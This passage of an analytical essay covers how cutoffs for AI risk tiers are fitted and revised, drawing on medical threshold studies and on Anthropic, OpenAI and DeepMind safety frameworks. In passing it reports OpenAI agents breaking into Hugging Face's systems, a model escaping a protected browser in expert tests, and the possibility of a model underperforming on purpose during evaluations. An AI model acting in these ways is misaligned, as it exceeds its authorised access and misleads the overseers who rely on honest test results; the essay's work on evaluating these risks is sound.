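The samples that gave cutoffs of 2 and 21 came from the same set of people, so an unusual cutoff does not by itself show that a study's patients are different. *Bias in diagnostic accuracy estimates due to data-driven cutoff selection* (Levis, Bhandari and colleagues, 2020) notes that researchers who find an unusual cutoff in a small study sometimes argue that their patients are different and need their own cutoff. A developer who fits a cutoff to a few models may be tempted to explain an odd result in the same way.

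AI cutoffs have the same general problem, and it is probably worse. Hardly any developer could collect 100 labelled models, and experts can't determine a model's tier as reliably as clinicians can determine by interview whether someone is depressed. The exact numbers don't carry over to AI, because the questionnaire has its own scale and sorts people into only two groups.

### Cutoffs that follow the average

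A larger sample makes a fitted cutoff more stable, but the cutoff may still not mark any real change in danger. Giannoni, Baruah and colleagues (2014), in *Do Optimal Prognostic Thresholds in Continuous Physiological Variables Really Exist?*, reviewed studies of peak oxygen uptake, the most oxygen a patient can use during exercise. Doctors use it to decide which heart failure patients need a transplant, often with a threshold of 14 millilitres per kilogram per minute.

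The review covers 33 studies with 8,946 patients. Eighteen studies found a statistically significant difference in prospects between patients above and below their oxygen uptake threshold. These thresholds ranged from 10 to 18 and depended mainly on how fit each study's patients were. The correlation between the threshold and the study's average oxygen uptake was 0.86. The other fifteen studies tested thresholds about three times as far from their own averages. Giannoni and colleagues found similar correlations for two other heart measurements, 0.90 for the share of blood the heart pumps out with each beat and 0.86 for a hormone called BNP.

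The researchers then simulated 1,500 patients whose yearly risk of death rose smoothly from almost zero to 15%. No threshold existed in this population, yet standard methods always found an "optimal" one near the average patient, so finding a threshold this way does not show that one exists. When the researchers analysed groups of 500 with different levels of risk, the threshold moved with the group's average, with a correlation of 0.99. The methods can still be useful, because they reliably found a real step in risk when it was distinctly larger than the smooth rise around it.

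One of the methods explains the pattern. It picks the cutoff with the highest sum of sensitivity (here, the share of patients who die that are above the cutoff) and specificity (the share of survivors below it). Write r(t) for the risk at score t and r̄ for the average risk in the sample. Raising the cutoff slightly past t loses sensitivity in proportion to r(t)/r̄ and gains specificity in proportion to (1 − r(t))/(1 − r̄). The two balance when

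$$r(t) = \bar{r}$$

The best cutoff is therefore the score at which the risk equals the sample's average risk. If risk rises in a straight line with the score, this cutoff is the average score.

Suppose the chance that an AI model contributes to a serious incident rises steadily from 0% at a score of 0 to 100% at a score of 100. If scores are spread evenly from 20 to 60 in one generation of models and from 50 to 90 in the next, this method puts the cutoff at 40 for the first generation and 70 for the second. A model that scores 60 is in the higher tier under the first cutoff and the lower tier under the second, although it is equally dangerous in both cases. If a developer refitted its cutoffs to each generation, they would rise as frontier models became more capable.

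Minimising the number of misplaced models avoids this drift. The best cutoff is then the score at which a model is equally likely to belong in either tier, which is 50 for both generations. But this only works if the labels keep the same meaning. Experts may call a model High because it stands out among the models of its year. As ordinary models improve, the same ability no longer stands out, so the labels drift, and so do the cutoffs fitted to them. Companies that measure risk relative to their competitors have the same problem even if they don't fit their cutoffs to data.

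Giannoni and colleagues distinguish the threshold that should guide treatment from the one that best separates patients. A transplant makes sense when a patient's oxygen uptake is so low that a transplant is safer than drugs. Finding that level requires data on patients with and without transplants, and better drugs would change it. A cutoff for AI safeguards likewise depends on how much harm the safeguards would prevent. If companies and governments improve their defences against cyberattacks, that may justify raising a cutoff, but a rise in the average model's score does not.

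### Remedies and their limits

Developers can check fitted cutoffs against cases they did not use for fitting. With twelve models, it is practical to leave out each model in turn, fit the cutoffs to the other eleven, and see where they place the one left out. With Yamasaki and Tanaka's rule for ties, this puts the models that scored 33, 38, 42, 70 and 74 in the wrong tier, an error rate of 5/12, compared with 2/12 on the cases used for fitting.

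Policy-set cutoffs of 40 and 70 misplace three of the twelve models, and leaving a model out doesn't change this because nobody fitted them to the labels. They did slightly worse than the fitted cutoffs when all twelve models were used for fitting, but they do better when each model is tested on cutoffs fitted without it. This shows that a developer should not replace policy-set cutoffs just because fitted ones do better on the cases used to fit them. It doesn't show that policy-set cutoffs are generally more accurate, since the data are invented and the difference is only two models.

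Leaving out one model at a time is too lenient a test if closely related models stay in the fitting data, so a fairer test would leave out the whole family. Developers can also overfit the check by trying several losses and tie rules and reporting the combination with the fewest errors. For medical predictions, Wynants and colleagues prefer validation on independent data, and consider it premature to fix a threshold before anyone has thoroughly studied how well the predictions perform. For AI, independent data could mean models from another developer, labelled by experts who had no part in the fitting.

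A bootstrap interval shows how uncertain a cutoff is. The developer draws twelve models at random from the original twelve, allowing repeats, fits the cutoffs to the draw, and repeats this thousands of times. The interval is the middle 95% of the resulting cutoffs. In the example, the model at 74 appears more often than the model at 70 in about 35% of draws, which pushes the upper cutoff above 74. About 11% of draws contain no tier 3 model at all, so nothing limits how high the cutoff can go. The interval for the upper cutoff therefore has no useful upper end, which accurately reflects the shortage of tier 3 models but does not fix it.

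Using only two tiers cuts the number of ways to sort twelve models from 91 to 13, but it lowers the worst-case gap only from 0.58 to 0.51. The main benefit of having fewer tiers is that a developer doesn't have to set a cutoff based on one or two models. The drawback is that models with quite different abilities get the same safeguards.

Information from outside the labelled cases can help more. Suppose an expert panel chose cutoffs of 40 and 70 and considered this pair ten times as likely to be right as the fitted pair, and that each label independently has a 1 in 6 chance of disagreeing with the right cutoffs. The fitted pair disagrees with one fewer label than the panel's pair, so the labels are (5/6)/(1/6) = 5 times as likely if the fitted pair is right as if the panel's pair is. The odds in favour of the panel's cutoffs therefore fall from 10:1 to 2:1. The developer would keep them for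 now, but one or two more cases where only the fitted pair matches the label could lead it to switch.

If the panel is badly wrong, the error will persist under this method until a lot of evidence builds up. Assuming a particular shape for the data carries a similar risk. *Optimum binary cut-off threshold of a diagnostic test* compares several ways of fitting cutoffs to simulated test results. The parametric method, which assumes a mathematical form for the data, gave by far the most stable cutoffs, but in most scenarios it consistently set them too high. A developer with that problem would get nearly the same cutoff from every sample and assign models too low a risk level each time.

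Prior information can also show that no cutoff is worth using. *ROC Analyses Based on Measuring Evidence Using the Relative Belief Ratio* uses a Bayesian method, which combines prior beliefs with data, to choose an age cutoff for predicting death among men. The best cutoff was 86.1 years (plausible range 75.9 to 86.7) under one measure of error and 35.7 years under another. The paper concludes that these data don't seem to contain a useful cutoff. AI developers should be prepared to accept the same result.

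### Moving a policy-set cutoff after seeing the results

A company that sets its cutoffs by policy can also overfit. If it looks at a model's results before choosing a cutoff, it fits the cutoff to a single case, usually a model it wants to release. Something similar seems to have happened in the heart studies. According to Giannoni and colleagues, the older studies tended to try several thresholds and pick the most significant one, or to use the middle of their own sample. Later studies tested the established threshold of 14, which was the least likely to give a significant result.

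A company that chooses its definition of a tier after seeing the results, even in good faith, will clear dangerous models more often than one that commits to a definition in advance. Suppose the company could defend four different definitions, and each has a 30% chance of putting a dangerous model below the cutoff. If the chances were independent, at least one definition would clear the model 76% of the time. Real definitions overlap, so the figure would be lower.

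According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company replaced its threshold for autonomous replication, a model's ability to copy itself and adapt without human help, with a checkpoint in October 2024. Reaching the checkpoint would lead to more testing instead of automatically triggering stricter safeguards. Anthropic explained that it had introduced the threshold while its understanding of the threats was still developing, and that it now believed these capabilities, at the levels first considered, did not require ASL-3 protections.

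The same revision dropped the requirement to use tests specified in advance. Anthropic argued that such tests may miss new risks or be too strict, and that its most accurate tests change too often for its board to approve them beforehand. These are real problems, but the change lets Anthropic make more of the decision after seeing the results.

Anthropic's revisions also tightened the rules in places. It added a threshold in 2024 for models that speed up AI research, and another in 2025 for models that help moderately resourced state weapons programmes.

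### The two thresholds revised in 2026

Anthropic rewrote two thresholds in the months before its August 2026 Risk Report, which assessed its models against the new wording. The first was CB-2, the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, CB-2 used to cover AI that can "significantly help" threat actors and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. The change took effect on 26 May. Anthropic explains it only briefly in its log, writing that the new version better tracks the threat it is concerned about.

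According to The Next Web, the August report found that Anthropic's models may give threat actors significant uplift but do not meet the new threshold. Anthropic had reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5 in June. Significant uplift seems very similar to significant help, so Mythos 5 might well have been in CB-2 under the old wording.

There is a reasonable case for the new wording. "Significantly help" is vague, and if a shortage of experts is the main barrier to a novel weapon, the threshold should depend on whether a model removes that barrier. Anthropic now describes the attackers as a team with, for example, millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes, and puts the number of scarce experts at perhaps a few hundred worldwide. It measures the model's help relative to a world where the best AI dates from 2023, so the threshold doesn't rise as ordinary models improve.

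Crossing CB-2 would also have placed only limited new demands on Anthropic. At that tier, the company plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses and to advise policymakers on the most worrying routes to a weapon. The same policy recommends much stricter security for the whole industry, but Anthropic does not promise to adopt it alone. Crossing would still have mattered because, according to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the company had hoped to use reaching an important threshold as an occasion to urge other companies and governments to act, and moving the threshold postpones that occasion.

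The second revision, in July, concerned automated research. Anthropic considers this threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible cause. The revision clarified that the observed rate of progress must double. If progress would have slowed to half its earlier rate without AI tools, and the tools bring it back to that rate, this does not count as a doubling, even though progress is twice as fast as it would have been without them. Anthropic excluded this case because the threshold is meant to capture the start of runaway self-improvement, and a steady trend may simply continue. It admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

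This revision looks less like an accommodation. Anthropic gave a full argument for it, and The Next Web reports that the company estimates AI has made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. If that estimate is right, Anthropic was probably below the threshold under either reading. Outsiders can't easily confirm the estimate, particularly since Anthropic's clearest tests no longer register improvements.

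The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, considers the research threshold harder to parse but fine. He finds the new CB-2 scenario reasonable as the main one, but worries that it ignores other ways a model could help someone make a weapon. He complains more broadly about commitments, since he expects any leading company whose model crosses a threshold in a seemingly harmless way to rewrite the threshold or otherwise ignore the crossing. He also expects these companies to act when a model is obviously dangerous but technically below the threshold, and thinks Anthropic's and OpenAI's release decisions have looked good so far.

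### Correcting a cutoff or accommodating a model

thezvi concedes that a rule companies could never relax would have to be lax from the start. But he wants a much higher bar for changes made in response to a pending event, and wants companies to honour a threshold even when they think a crossing should not count. This would mean some unnecessary safeguards or a delayed release, but it would give outsiders evidence that the company will honour its other thresholds when doing so becomes burdensome.

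A correction should rest on a reason that would hold equally well if no model were near the cutoff. The argument about the observed rate of progress meets this standard because it doesn't depend on any model's results. The argument that scarce expertise is the real barrier to novel weapons could meet it too, but Anthropic would need to explain why the other kinds of help covered by the old wording no longer matter. The timing of the CB-2 change is suspicious, but it doesn't prove anything about the motive.

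Stelling and colleagues found that some companies' commitments had weakened without clear justification. They note that outsiders can't easily tell legitimate adaptation from weakening unless companies publish their changes and the reasons for them. Anthropic publishes a log of its changes, and could also rate its recent models under both the old and the new wording. If a revision changed the tier of only the model awaiting release, readers would know to look closely at the reasons.

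Independent review can help if the reviewers examine the change to the threshold as well as the model. For Mythos 5.1, the *Review of the CB risk determination* agreed that the model probably does not meet CB-2, but that does not settle whether Anthropic should have moved the threshold. Reviewers also need access. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says that, for the February 2026 report, METR saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version and received answers to more than two dozen questions. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, can now request an outside review of each report, but had not requested one for August.

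A company could also apply the old threshold to any model it has already begun testing and use the new one only for later models. This delay would remove most of the incentive to rewrite a threshold for a single release. Stricter thresholds should take effect immediately, because waiting would leave a model the company now considers dangerous without the safeguards for its tier.

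## Unequal costs of rating a model too low or too high

Applying stricter thresholds at once and looser ones after a delay makes sense if missing a danger is worse than taking an unnecessary precaution. The absolute loss gives both mistakes equal weight. A developer that disagrees can weight them differently and calculate the cutoff from those weights, or cap the share of dangerous models it is willing to miss. In practice, companies more often leave a safety margin or choose the more cautious rating when they are unsure.

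### Who pays for each mistake

A developer that places a model in too low a tier releases it with safeguards too weak for what the model can do. If an attack follows, its victims bear most of the harm. The developer may lose customers or face lawsuits, but is unlikely to pay for all the damage.

If the tier is too high, the developer bears the burden first. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers, and reports that a significant number of research projects were waiting for more secure systems in August. Much of this followed an incident in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The figures therefore show the burden of strict safeguards, but not how much of it came from a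 tier rating.

Rating a model too high can also burden its users. OpenAI warns that the extra checks on its Astra model can slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including long-running tasks with no obvious link to cybersecurity. At first, only a small group of testers would get access for advanced cybersecurity work. Over-classification can therefore make people less safe too, because a model that finds software flaws for attackers can also find them for the people who have to fix them.

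Rating a model too low or too high does more harm at higher tiers. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires the company to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. Wrongly rating a model Critical could therefore stop a useful project, rather than making it slower and more expensive as a wrong High rating does.

### From costs to a cutoff

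Let p be the probability that a model belongs above a particular cutoff. Wrongly placing it below costs c_under, and wrongly placing it above costs c_over. The expected cost is p × c_under if the developer places the model below the cutoff and (1 − p) × c_over if it places the model above. Placing it above is at least as good when p × c_under ≥ (1 − p) × c_over, which rearranges to

$$p \ge \frac{c_{\text{over}}}{c_{\text{over}} + c_{\text{under}}}$$

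If rating a model too low is as bad as rating it too high, the model goes above the cutoff when it has at least a 50% chance of belonging there. If rating it too low is ten times as bad, a 1/11 (9.1%) chance is enough.

The same rule works for several tiers if the cost is proportional to the number of tiers missed. A model that belongs in tier 3 but is placed in tier 1 is on the wrong side of two cutoffs and costs 2 × c_under, so the developer can decide each cutoff separately. In the earlier example of ordinal logistic regression, a model that scored 55 had an 18% chance of belonging in tier 1, 64% in tier 2 and 18% in tier 3. If c_under is 10 times c_over, the model goes in tier 3, because its 18% chance of belonging there is above the 9.1% threshold. The expected cost, in units of c_over, is about 1.0 for tier 3 and 2.0 for tier 2, even though tier 2 is much more likely to be correct.

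Turning the probability into a score requires knowing how quickly it rises. Suppose the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), rise by one for every five points on the test. If t₀ is the score at which the odds are even, the cutoff is

$$t = t_0 - 5 \ln\frac{c_{\text{under}}}{c_{\text{over}}}$$

| Cost of under-classification to over-classification | Lowest probability that puts a model above the cutoff | Points below the even-odds score |
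|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 50% | 0 |
| 2 to 1 | 33% | 3.5 |
| 10 to 1 | 9.1% | 11.5 |
| 20 to 1 | 4.8% | 15 |
| 100 to 1 | 1.0% | 23 |

The ratio does not have to be exact, because raising it from 10 to 20 moves the cutoff by only 3.5 points. How well the test separates the tiers can matter as much. If the log-odds rose by one for every ten points, all the distances in the last column would double. A developer with a poor test therefore has to put many more harmless models under strict safeguards to get the same protection.

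A developer might also want a higher ratio for its top tier, where rating a model too low does more damage, but this can leave the tier below empty. Suppose the even-odds scores are 40 and 50, and the developer uses a ratio of 10 to 1 for the lower cutoff and 100 to 1 for the upper one. The lower cutoff moves to 28.5 and the upper one to 27. No model would then go in the middle tier, because any model that scored high enough to leave the lowest tier would also score high enough for the highest.

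### Estimating the ratio

The cost of rating a model too low is only the harm that the missing safeguards would have prevented, minus the cost of running them. In the invented example of harm limits, safeguards had to prevent $200 million of harm a year from a model in the higher tier. If they cost $20 million a year whether or not the model needs them, leaving them out by mistake loses a net $180 million a year, while applying them by mistake wastes $20 million. The ratio is 9 to 1, so the safeguards are worthwhile once the chance that the model needs them reaches 10%.

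A developer that considered only its own costs would decide differently. If it expected to bear 5% of the harm, safeguards on a model that needs them would save it $10 million and cost it $20 million. It would therefore never apply them, even if it were certain that the model belonged in the higher tier. Real developers have other reasons to be careful, including the law and their own principles. Still, the ratio depends on whose costs are counted, so a developer that publishes one should say whether it counts harm to outsiders in full.

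### What a ratio does to twelve models

In the twelve-model example, treating a rating that is too low as 10 times as bad as one that is too high breaks the ties between otherwise equally good cutoffs. The best cutoffs are then 35.5 and 66.5, with a total penalty of 2, compared with 20 for 46 and 79.5.

Raising the ratio to 100 or 1,000 does not change the fitted cutoffs, because they already place no labelled model below its correct tier. The formula would lower the cutoffs by another 11.5 points for each tenfold increase, but it relies on an assumed probability curve. Twelve cases are too few to show how likely a model that scores 30 is to belong in tier 2.

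Penalising under-classification also gives less protection on new models than it seems to. If the developer again leaves out each model in turn, this time with a 10-to-1 penalty, the models that scored 38 and 70 still end up a tier too low, because leaving out either one raises the cutoff it had kept low. Three other models end up too high, which brings the total penalty to 23. The policy-set cutoffs of 40 and 70 give a total of 12. Lowering them by 11.5 points, to 28.5 and 58.5, reduces the total to 4, with no model placed too low. The data are invented and the 11.5 points depend on the assumed curve, but with so few cases, deliberately lowering the cutoffs may well protect better than a heavier penalty.

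### Unequal costs in ovarian cancer

Medicine has a worked example with real patients. ADNEX is a statistical model that uses a woman's age, a blood test and an ultrasound scan to estimate the risk that her ovarian tumour is malignant. A doctor needs a cutoff on that risk to decide who should have further treatment.

The cutoff that misclassifies the fewest women is 31%. At that level, Wynants and colleagues report a sensitivity of 0.88 and a specificity of 0.85, so ADNEX catches 88% of cancers and correctly clears 85% of benign tumours. They then estimated what each outcome costs, measured as the percentage of women who die or become severely ill. The figure is 95 if doctors miss a cancer and 15 if they find and treat it, so finding one is worth 80. Operating on a benign tumour costs 5 because of complications, and leaving one alone costs nothing. The cutoff is therefore

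$$\frac{5}{5 + 80} \approx 0.06$$

or 6%. Sensitivity rises to 0.98 and specificity falls to 0.61.

In their data, 41% of the women had cancer. Among 1,000 such women, lowering the cutoff from 31%, which gives the fewest errors, to 6% would reduce missed cancers from about 49 to 8 but raise false alarms from about 89 to 230. Given the harm assigned to each type of error, avoidable deaths and severe illnesses would fall from about 44 to 18.

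Wynants and colleagues argue that the patient data alone could not have determined the 6% cutoff. The data record each woman's predicted risk and whether she had cancer, but not how bad each mistake is. Minimising the number of mistakes assumes that a missed cancer and an unnecessary operation are equally bad. How bad each mistake is also depends on the setting. An operation needs a higher cutoff than a scan, and false alarms are worse where waiting lists are long because they delay treatment for women who need it. Patients and doctors often value outcomes differently, and even reliable estimates of how bad a mistake is may not suit another country or decade.

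Where there is no agreement on exactly how bad each kind of error is, they suggest asking how many false alarms people would accept to find one true case. Accepting 16 unnecessary operations for each cancer found gives the same 6% cutoff. A more cautious person might go as low as 1%, while for a severe illness the cutoff should rarely exceed 50%. Researchers can then show how the predictions perform across this range of cutoffs instead of choosing one for everyone.

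This kind of question works well for AI. A regulator could ask a panel how many harmless models it would put under strict safeguards to avoid missing one dangerous model, which is easier to answer than what dollar value to put on a catastrophe. The calculation is less suited to AI, because a capability score is not a calibrated risk and a developer, unlike the woman with the tumour, does not bear the consequences of both mistakes.

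### Capping the share of missed models

In Neyman-Pearson classification, someone decides what rate of the more serious mistake is tolerable, and the data then determine the cutoff that stays within this limit with as few other mistakes as possible. Nobody has to specify how much worse one mistake is than the other. The original version handles two classes. *Hierarchical Neyman-Pearson Classification for Prioritizing Severe Disease Categories in COVID-19 Patient Data* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) extends it to several ordered classes.

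Their method needs two numbers for every class except the least severe. The first, α, is the highest tolerable rate of under-classification. The second, δ, is the tolerable chance that the true rate exceeds α because the data happened to be misleading. (Wang and colleagues number their classes from most to least severe, so their class 1 corresponds to the highest tier here.)

With a single finished score, the procedure is short. The developer takes n models that are known to belong in a tier and that played no part in designing the score, and lines them up from lowest to highest. It puts the cutoff for entering the tier at the k-th lowest score. The chance that the true rate of under-classification exceeds α is then at most

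$$\sum_{j=0}^{k-1} \binom{n}{j} \alpha^j (1-\alpha)^{n-j}$$

The developer uses the largest k that keeps this sum at or below δ, because a higher cutoff means fewer harmless models above it.

The safest choice is k = 1, the lowest score in the group. The sum is then (1 − α)ⁿ, so the smallest group that can support the guarantee has

$$n \ge \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln(1-\alpha)}$$

If α and δ are both 5%, this gives 58.4, or 59 models. The cutoff can move up to the second-lowest score once there are 93. A developer with fewer than 59 has to accept a weaker promise:

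| Held-out models in the tier | Lowest under-classification rate it can guarantee with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |

Only two of the twelve models belong in tier 3. Setting the upper cutoff at the lower of their scores, 70, guarantees only that it will miss no more than 78% of future tier 3 models. Applying the same method to the five tier 2 models sets the lower cutoff at 38, which is guaranteed to miss no more than 45% of future tier 2 models. These cutoffs sort the twelve models the same way the 10 to 1 ratio did, but this method also limits the share of models missed, and such high limits show how little the data support the cutoffs.

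The guarantee also assumes that the cases are independent and that future models resemble the held-out ones. Models from one family are not independent, and the guarantee might not cover a new kind of model.

### What the guarantee costs

Wang and colleagues tested the method on 864 people, of whom 318 had severe COVID-19, 353 had mild or moderate disease and 193 were healthy. They classified people by gene activity in their blood cells, which they summarised in four ways and combined with three standard classification methods. The ordinary versions of these methods, which minimise total mistakes, missed more than 20% of severe cases on average in every combination.

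The researchers then set α and δ at 20%. With the best combination, the share of severe cases missed fell from 23% to 17%, and the overall error rate rose only from 25% to 26%. With one of the worst combinations, the share missed fell from 47% to 17%, but the method now labelled 64% of moderate patients and 59% of healthy people as severe. The guarantee held in both cases, but when the score was poor, the method met it by putting most people in the top class.

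Likewise, an AI developer with a weak test could promise to miss few Critical models only by treating a large share of its ordinary models as Critical. A regulator that sets α should also ask for the rate of over-classification, because the guarantee does not limit it.

Simpler approaches did worse in the researchers' simulations. Picking the cutoff that misses 5% of the held-out cases gave a true miss rate that averaged around 5% but exceeded about 7.4% in one run in twenty. With the Neyman-Pearson cutoff, the miss rate exceeded 4.5% in one run in twenty. Several ordinal regression methods had average under-classification rates of 10% to 40% and gave users no way to set a limit.

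Wang and colleagues prefer a limit on the error rate to a cost ratio because they find costs harder to choose and interpret. When they tried weighting the classes, they needed weights of 80, 50 and 1 for one classification method and 15, 10 and 1 for another to reach roughly the same overall error as their own approach. That is a fair objection to using weights to hit a target error rate. But a 5% limit does not account for the cost of unnecessary safeguards, and someone who considers that cost may find 5% too strict or too lax.

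Users must still make the choice themselves when they apply the method with software. *HNPclassifier* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) presents a program for the method that accepts users' own finished scores. The program requires users to enter α, δ and the order of importance of the classes, and has no defaults for any of these.

### Alert thresholds and safety margins

Google DeepMind addresses the same imbalance by setting alert thresholds below its critical capability levels, since a false alarm leads only to an unnecessary review. If an unnecessary review is a hundredth as bad as missing a dangerous model, a review is worthwhile whenever there is at least about a 1% chance that the model has reached the critical level.

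After an early alert prompts a review, the developer still has to decide whether to add safeguards. It may judge the model to be below the critical level, as Google DeepMind did with Gemini 2.5 Pro, but still think there is, for example, a 20% chance that this judgement is wrong. Declining to add safeguards would then imply that the developer considers missing a critical model less than four times as bad as restricting a harmless one.

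The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice requires companies that sign it to include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin has to suit the risk and allow for uncertainty, for instance about whether tests revealed everything a model can do. The Code leaves the size of the margin to each company.

A margin of m points below the even-odds score implies a cost ratio of

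$$\frac{c_{\text{under}}}{c_{\text{over}}} = e^{m/s}$$

where s is the number of points over which the log-odds rise by one. Ten points imply a ratio of 7.4 to 1 on a test where s is 5, but only 2.7 to 1 where s is 10. A company that kept the same margin after switching to a less informative test would become less cautious without changing any number in its framework.

A margin also has to cover both measurement error and the unequal costs of rating a model too low or too high. If a test typically understates what a model can do by ten points, a ten-point margin only corrects the measurement and leaves nothing for the unequal costs. OpenAI's 2025 framework keeps one such correction separate. If a model may be underperforming on purpose during tests, the company can use a conservative upper bound on its results, then decide how cautious to be with a figure that already allows for that possibility.

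### OpenAI's "cannot rule out" rule

OpenAI had treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High because it could not rule out that level. In August 2026, after a few days of internal tests and expert assessments, it applied the same standard to Astra for the Critical level. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* stressed that the finding was preliminary and OpenAI had not yet classified the model as Critical.

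OpenAI acted on the Astra finding anyway. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company would slow development until the right safeguards were in place. From 7 August, OpenAI required monitoring whenever Astra used tools. Previously, it had required this only for certain training and evaluation. Other restrictions from that summer, including a two-week pause in some training, are harder to attribute to the finding because OpenAI was also responding to the Hugging Face incident.

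Gathering firmer evidence took until 1 September. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on this version than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by experts, Astra broke out of a well-protected browser and took control of the computer running it. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to gain full privileges. OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold.

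For those 25 days, the precautions covered Astra, which OpenAI later decided did need them. Had it waited for the firmer evidence, Astra would have been under weaker controls. This supports the rule, but one confirmed case cannot show how often the rule raises false alarms. GPT-5.3-Codex gives little help in estimating that, because OpenAI had no definitive evidence for the model's High rating when it released it.

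Applying the rule was also less disruptive than the written framework suggests. The 2025 text calls for halting development of a Critical model until suitable safeguards have been specified. OpenAI paused only the work that did not meet its new controls, and on 28 August it restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra. The new controls were arguably the missing safeguards standard. A partial pause disrupts less work than a halt, which makes it reasonable to act on a lower probability. But it may also prevent less harm, so the ratio of harm prevented to disruption does not necessarily rise.

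Under its "cannot rule out" standard, OpenAI must treat some small probability as ruled out, since it releases models below its top tiers without claiming certainty about them. It has not said what that probability is. If it is 5%, the company is acting as though under-classification is 19 times as bad as over-classification, and if it is 1%, 99 times as bad. Taken literally, the standard would make the ratio infinite, because almost nothing has a probability of exactly zero.

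None of these devices comes with a stated cost ratio. Outsiders cannot work one out from a developer's cutoffs because they don't know how likely a model at the cutoff is to belong in the higher tier. In November, OpenAI wrote that its safety requirements slow the release of new models but give it greater confidence to proceed. It did not quantify this trade-off. A developer reluctant to publish a cost ratio could instead publish the probability below which it considers a tier ruled out, since either number determines the other.

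## When the statistical model behind the cutoffs is wrong

A developer that publishes such a probability usually calculates it with a statistical model that makes assumptions about how danger rises with the score. The table of cost ratios, for instance, assumed that the log-odds rise by one for every five points. A model is misspecified if it cannot represent the true relation between score and tier.

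More data will not correct a wrong statistical model. In *Remarks on Loss Function of Threshold Method for Ordinal Regression Problem*, Yamasaki and Tanaka split the error of a fitted method into two parts. The estimation error, which includes overfitting, comes from having a limited number of cases and should shrink as that number grows. The approximation error would remain even with unlimited cases, and it depends on the method and on the true relation.

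### What Fisher consistency guarantees

Ordinal regression has a possible source of approximation error built in, because the computer minimises a surrogate loss while the user cares about the task loss. A surrogate is Fisher consistent with a task loss if minimising the first always minimises the second, given full knowledge of the population. Write A(f) for the average surrogate loss of a decision rule f, L(f) for its average task loss, and a star for the lowest possible value. Then for every possible population,

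$$A(f) = A^* \;\Rightarrow\; L(f) = L^*$$

Pedregosa and colleagues proved that many popular methods have this property. If the penalty φ is convex, the all-threshold loss is consistent with the absolute loss if and only if φ has a single, negative slope at zero. The same condition makes the immediate-threshold loss consistent with the zero-one loss. The hinge penalty meets the condition because its corner is at 1. The penalty max(0, −z) does not, because its corner is at zero, and placing every case exactly on the boundaries would give zero penalty without sorting the cases.

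Pedregosa and colleagues also constructed a consistent surrogate for any task loss that depends only on how many tiers the assignment is off, provided that the loss never decreases as the miss gets larger. The proof doesn't cover asymmetric losses, such as one that treats under-classification as ten times as bad as over-classification, but they conjecture that the result extends to such losses.

A bigger limitation is that the proofs assume each case's distance from each boundary can be set separately. A threshold method gives each case one score and uses the same boundaries for all of them, and under that restriction the proofs no longer hold. Pedregosa and colleagues found that the logistic versions still work if the ratio between the odds that a case belongs in tier 1 and the odds that it belongs in tier 2 or lower is the same for every case. The same must be true for each further pair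 of neighbouring tiers.

The earlier logistic example, with boundaries at 4 and 7, meets this condition by design. The two odds are 0.22 and 4.5 for the model that scored 55, and 0.82 and 16.4 for the model that scored 42. In both cases, the second is about 20 times the first. There is no particular reason for real AI models to follow this pattern, and Pedregosa and colleagues call the condition "very stringent". A method may still work well when the condition fails, but the theorem no longer guarantees it.

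### Either harmless or very dangerous

Some capabilities have a bottleneck. Suppose an AI model needs many skills to attack a network on its own, but the others are useless if it can't avoid detection. If the developer tests every skill except avoiding detection, a model with middling results could be harmless or very dangerous. It might have a 48% chance of belonging in tier 1, a 10% chance of tier 2 and a 42% chance of tier 3, so the probabilities have two peaks with a dip at tier 2.

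The ordinal logistic model can produce two peaks only if its boundaries are so close together that tier 2 is not the most likely tier at any score. It therefore cannot describe a test on which some models clearly belong in tier 2 and others are either harmless or very dangerous.

Even a developer that knew the exact probabilities would face an awkward choice. The expected losses are:

| Tier assigned | Zero-one loss | Absolute loss | Absolute loss, under-classification 10 times as bad |
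|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.94 | 9.40 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 4.68 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 1.06 | 1.06 |

Each loss favours a different tier. The absolute loss favours tier 2, where the AI model is least likely to belong, because tier 2 is never more than one tier away from the correct one. That would make sense if tier 2 safeguards gave half the protection of tier 3 safeguards. If they would barely slow down a tier 3 model, the absolute loss is the wrong choice. Testing whether the model can avoid detection would help more than any choice of loss.

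Yamasaki and Tanaka conjectured that typical threshold methods do poorly when the tier probabilities for a case have more than one peak, and tested this in a simulation with ten tiers. They used the true tier probabilities for 100 kinds of case, so there was no estimation error. With one peak per case, the lowest possible error rate in one of their settings was 35%, and every method with a smooth loss achieved it. They then shuffled the tiers so that most cases had several peaks. The lowest possible error rate was still 35%, but the 21 threshold methods had error rates between 45% and 63%.

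The damage was smaller under the absolute loss. The best possible average error was 0.67 tiers, and 18 of the 21 methods had average errors between 0.71 and 0.80. Yamasaki and Tanaka considered the shuffled data an extreme case, not a realistic one for ordered categories. AI risk tiers with one bottleneck would probably be less scrambled.

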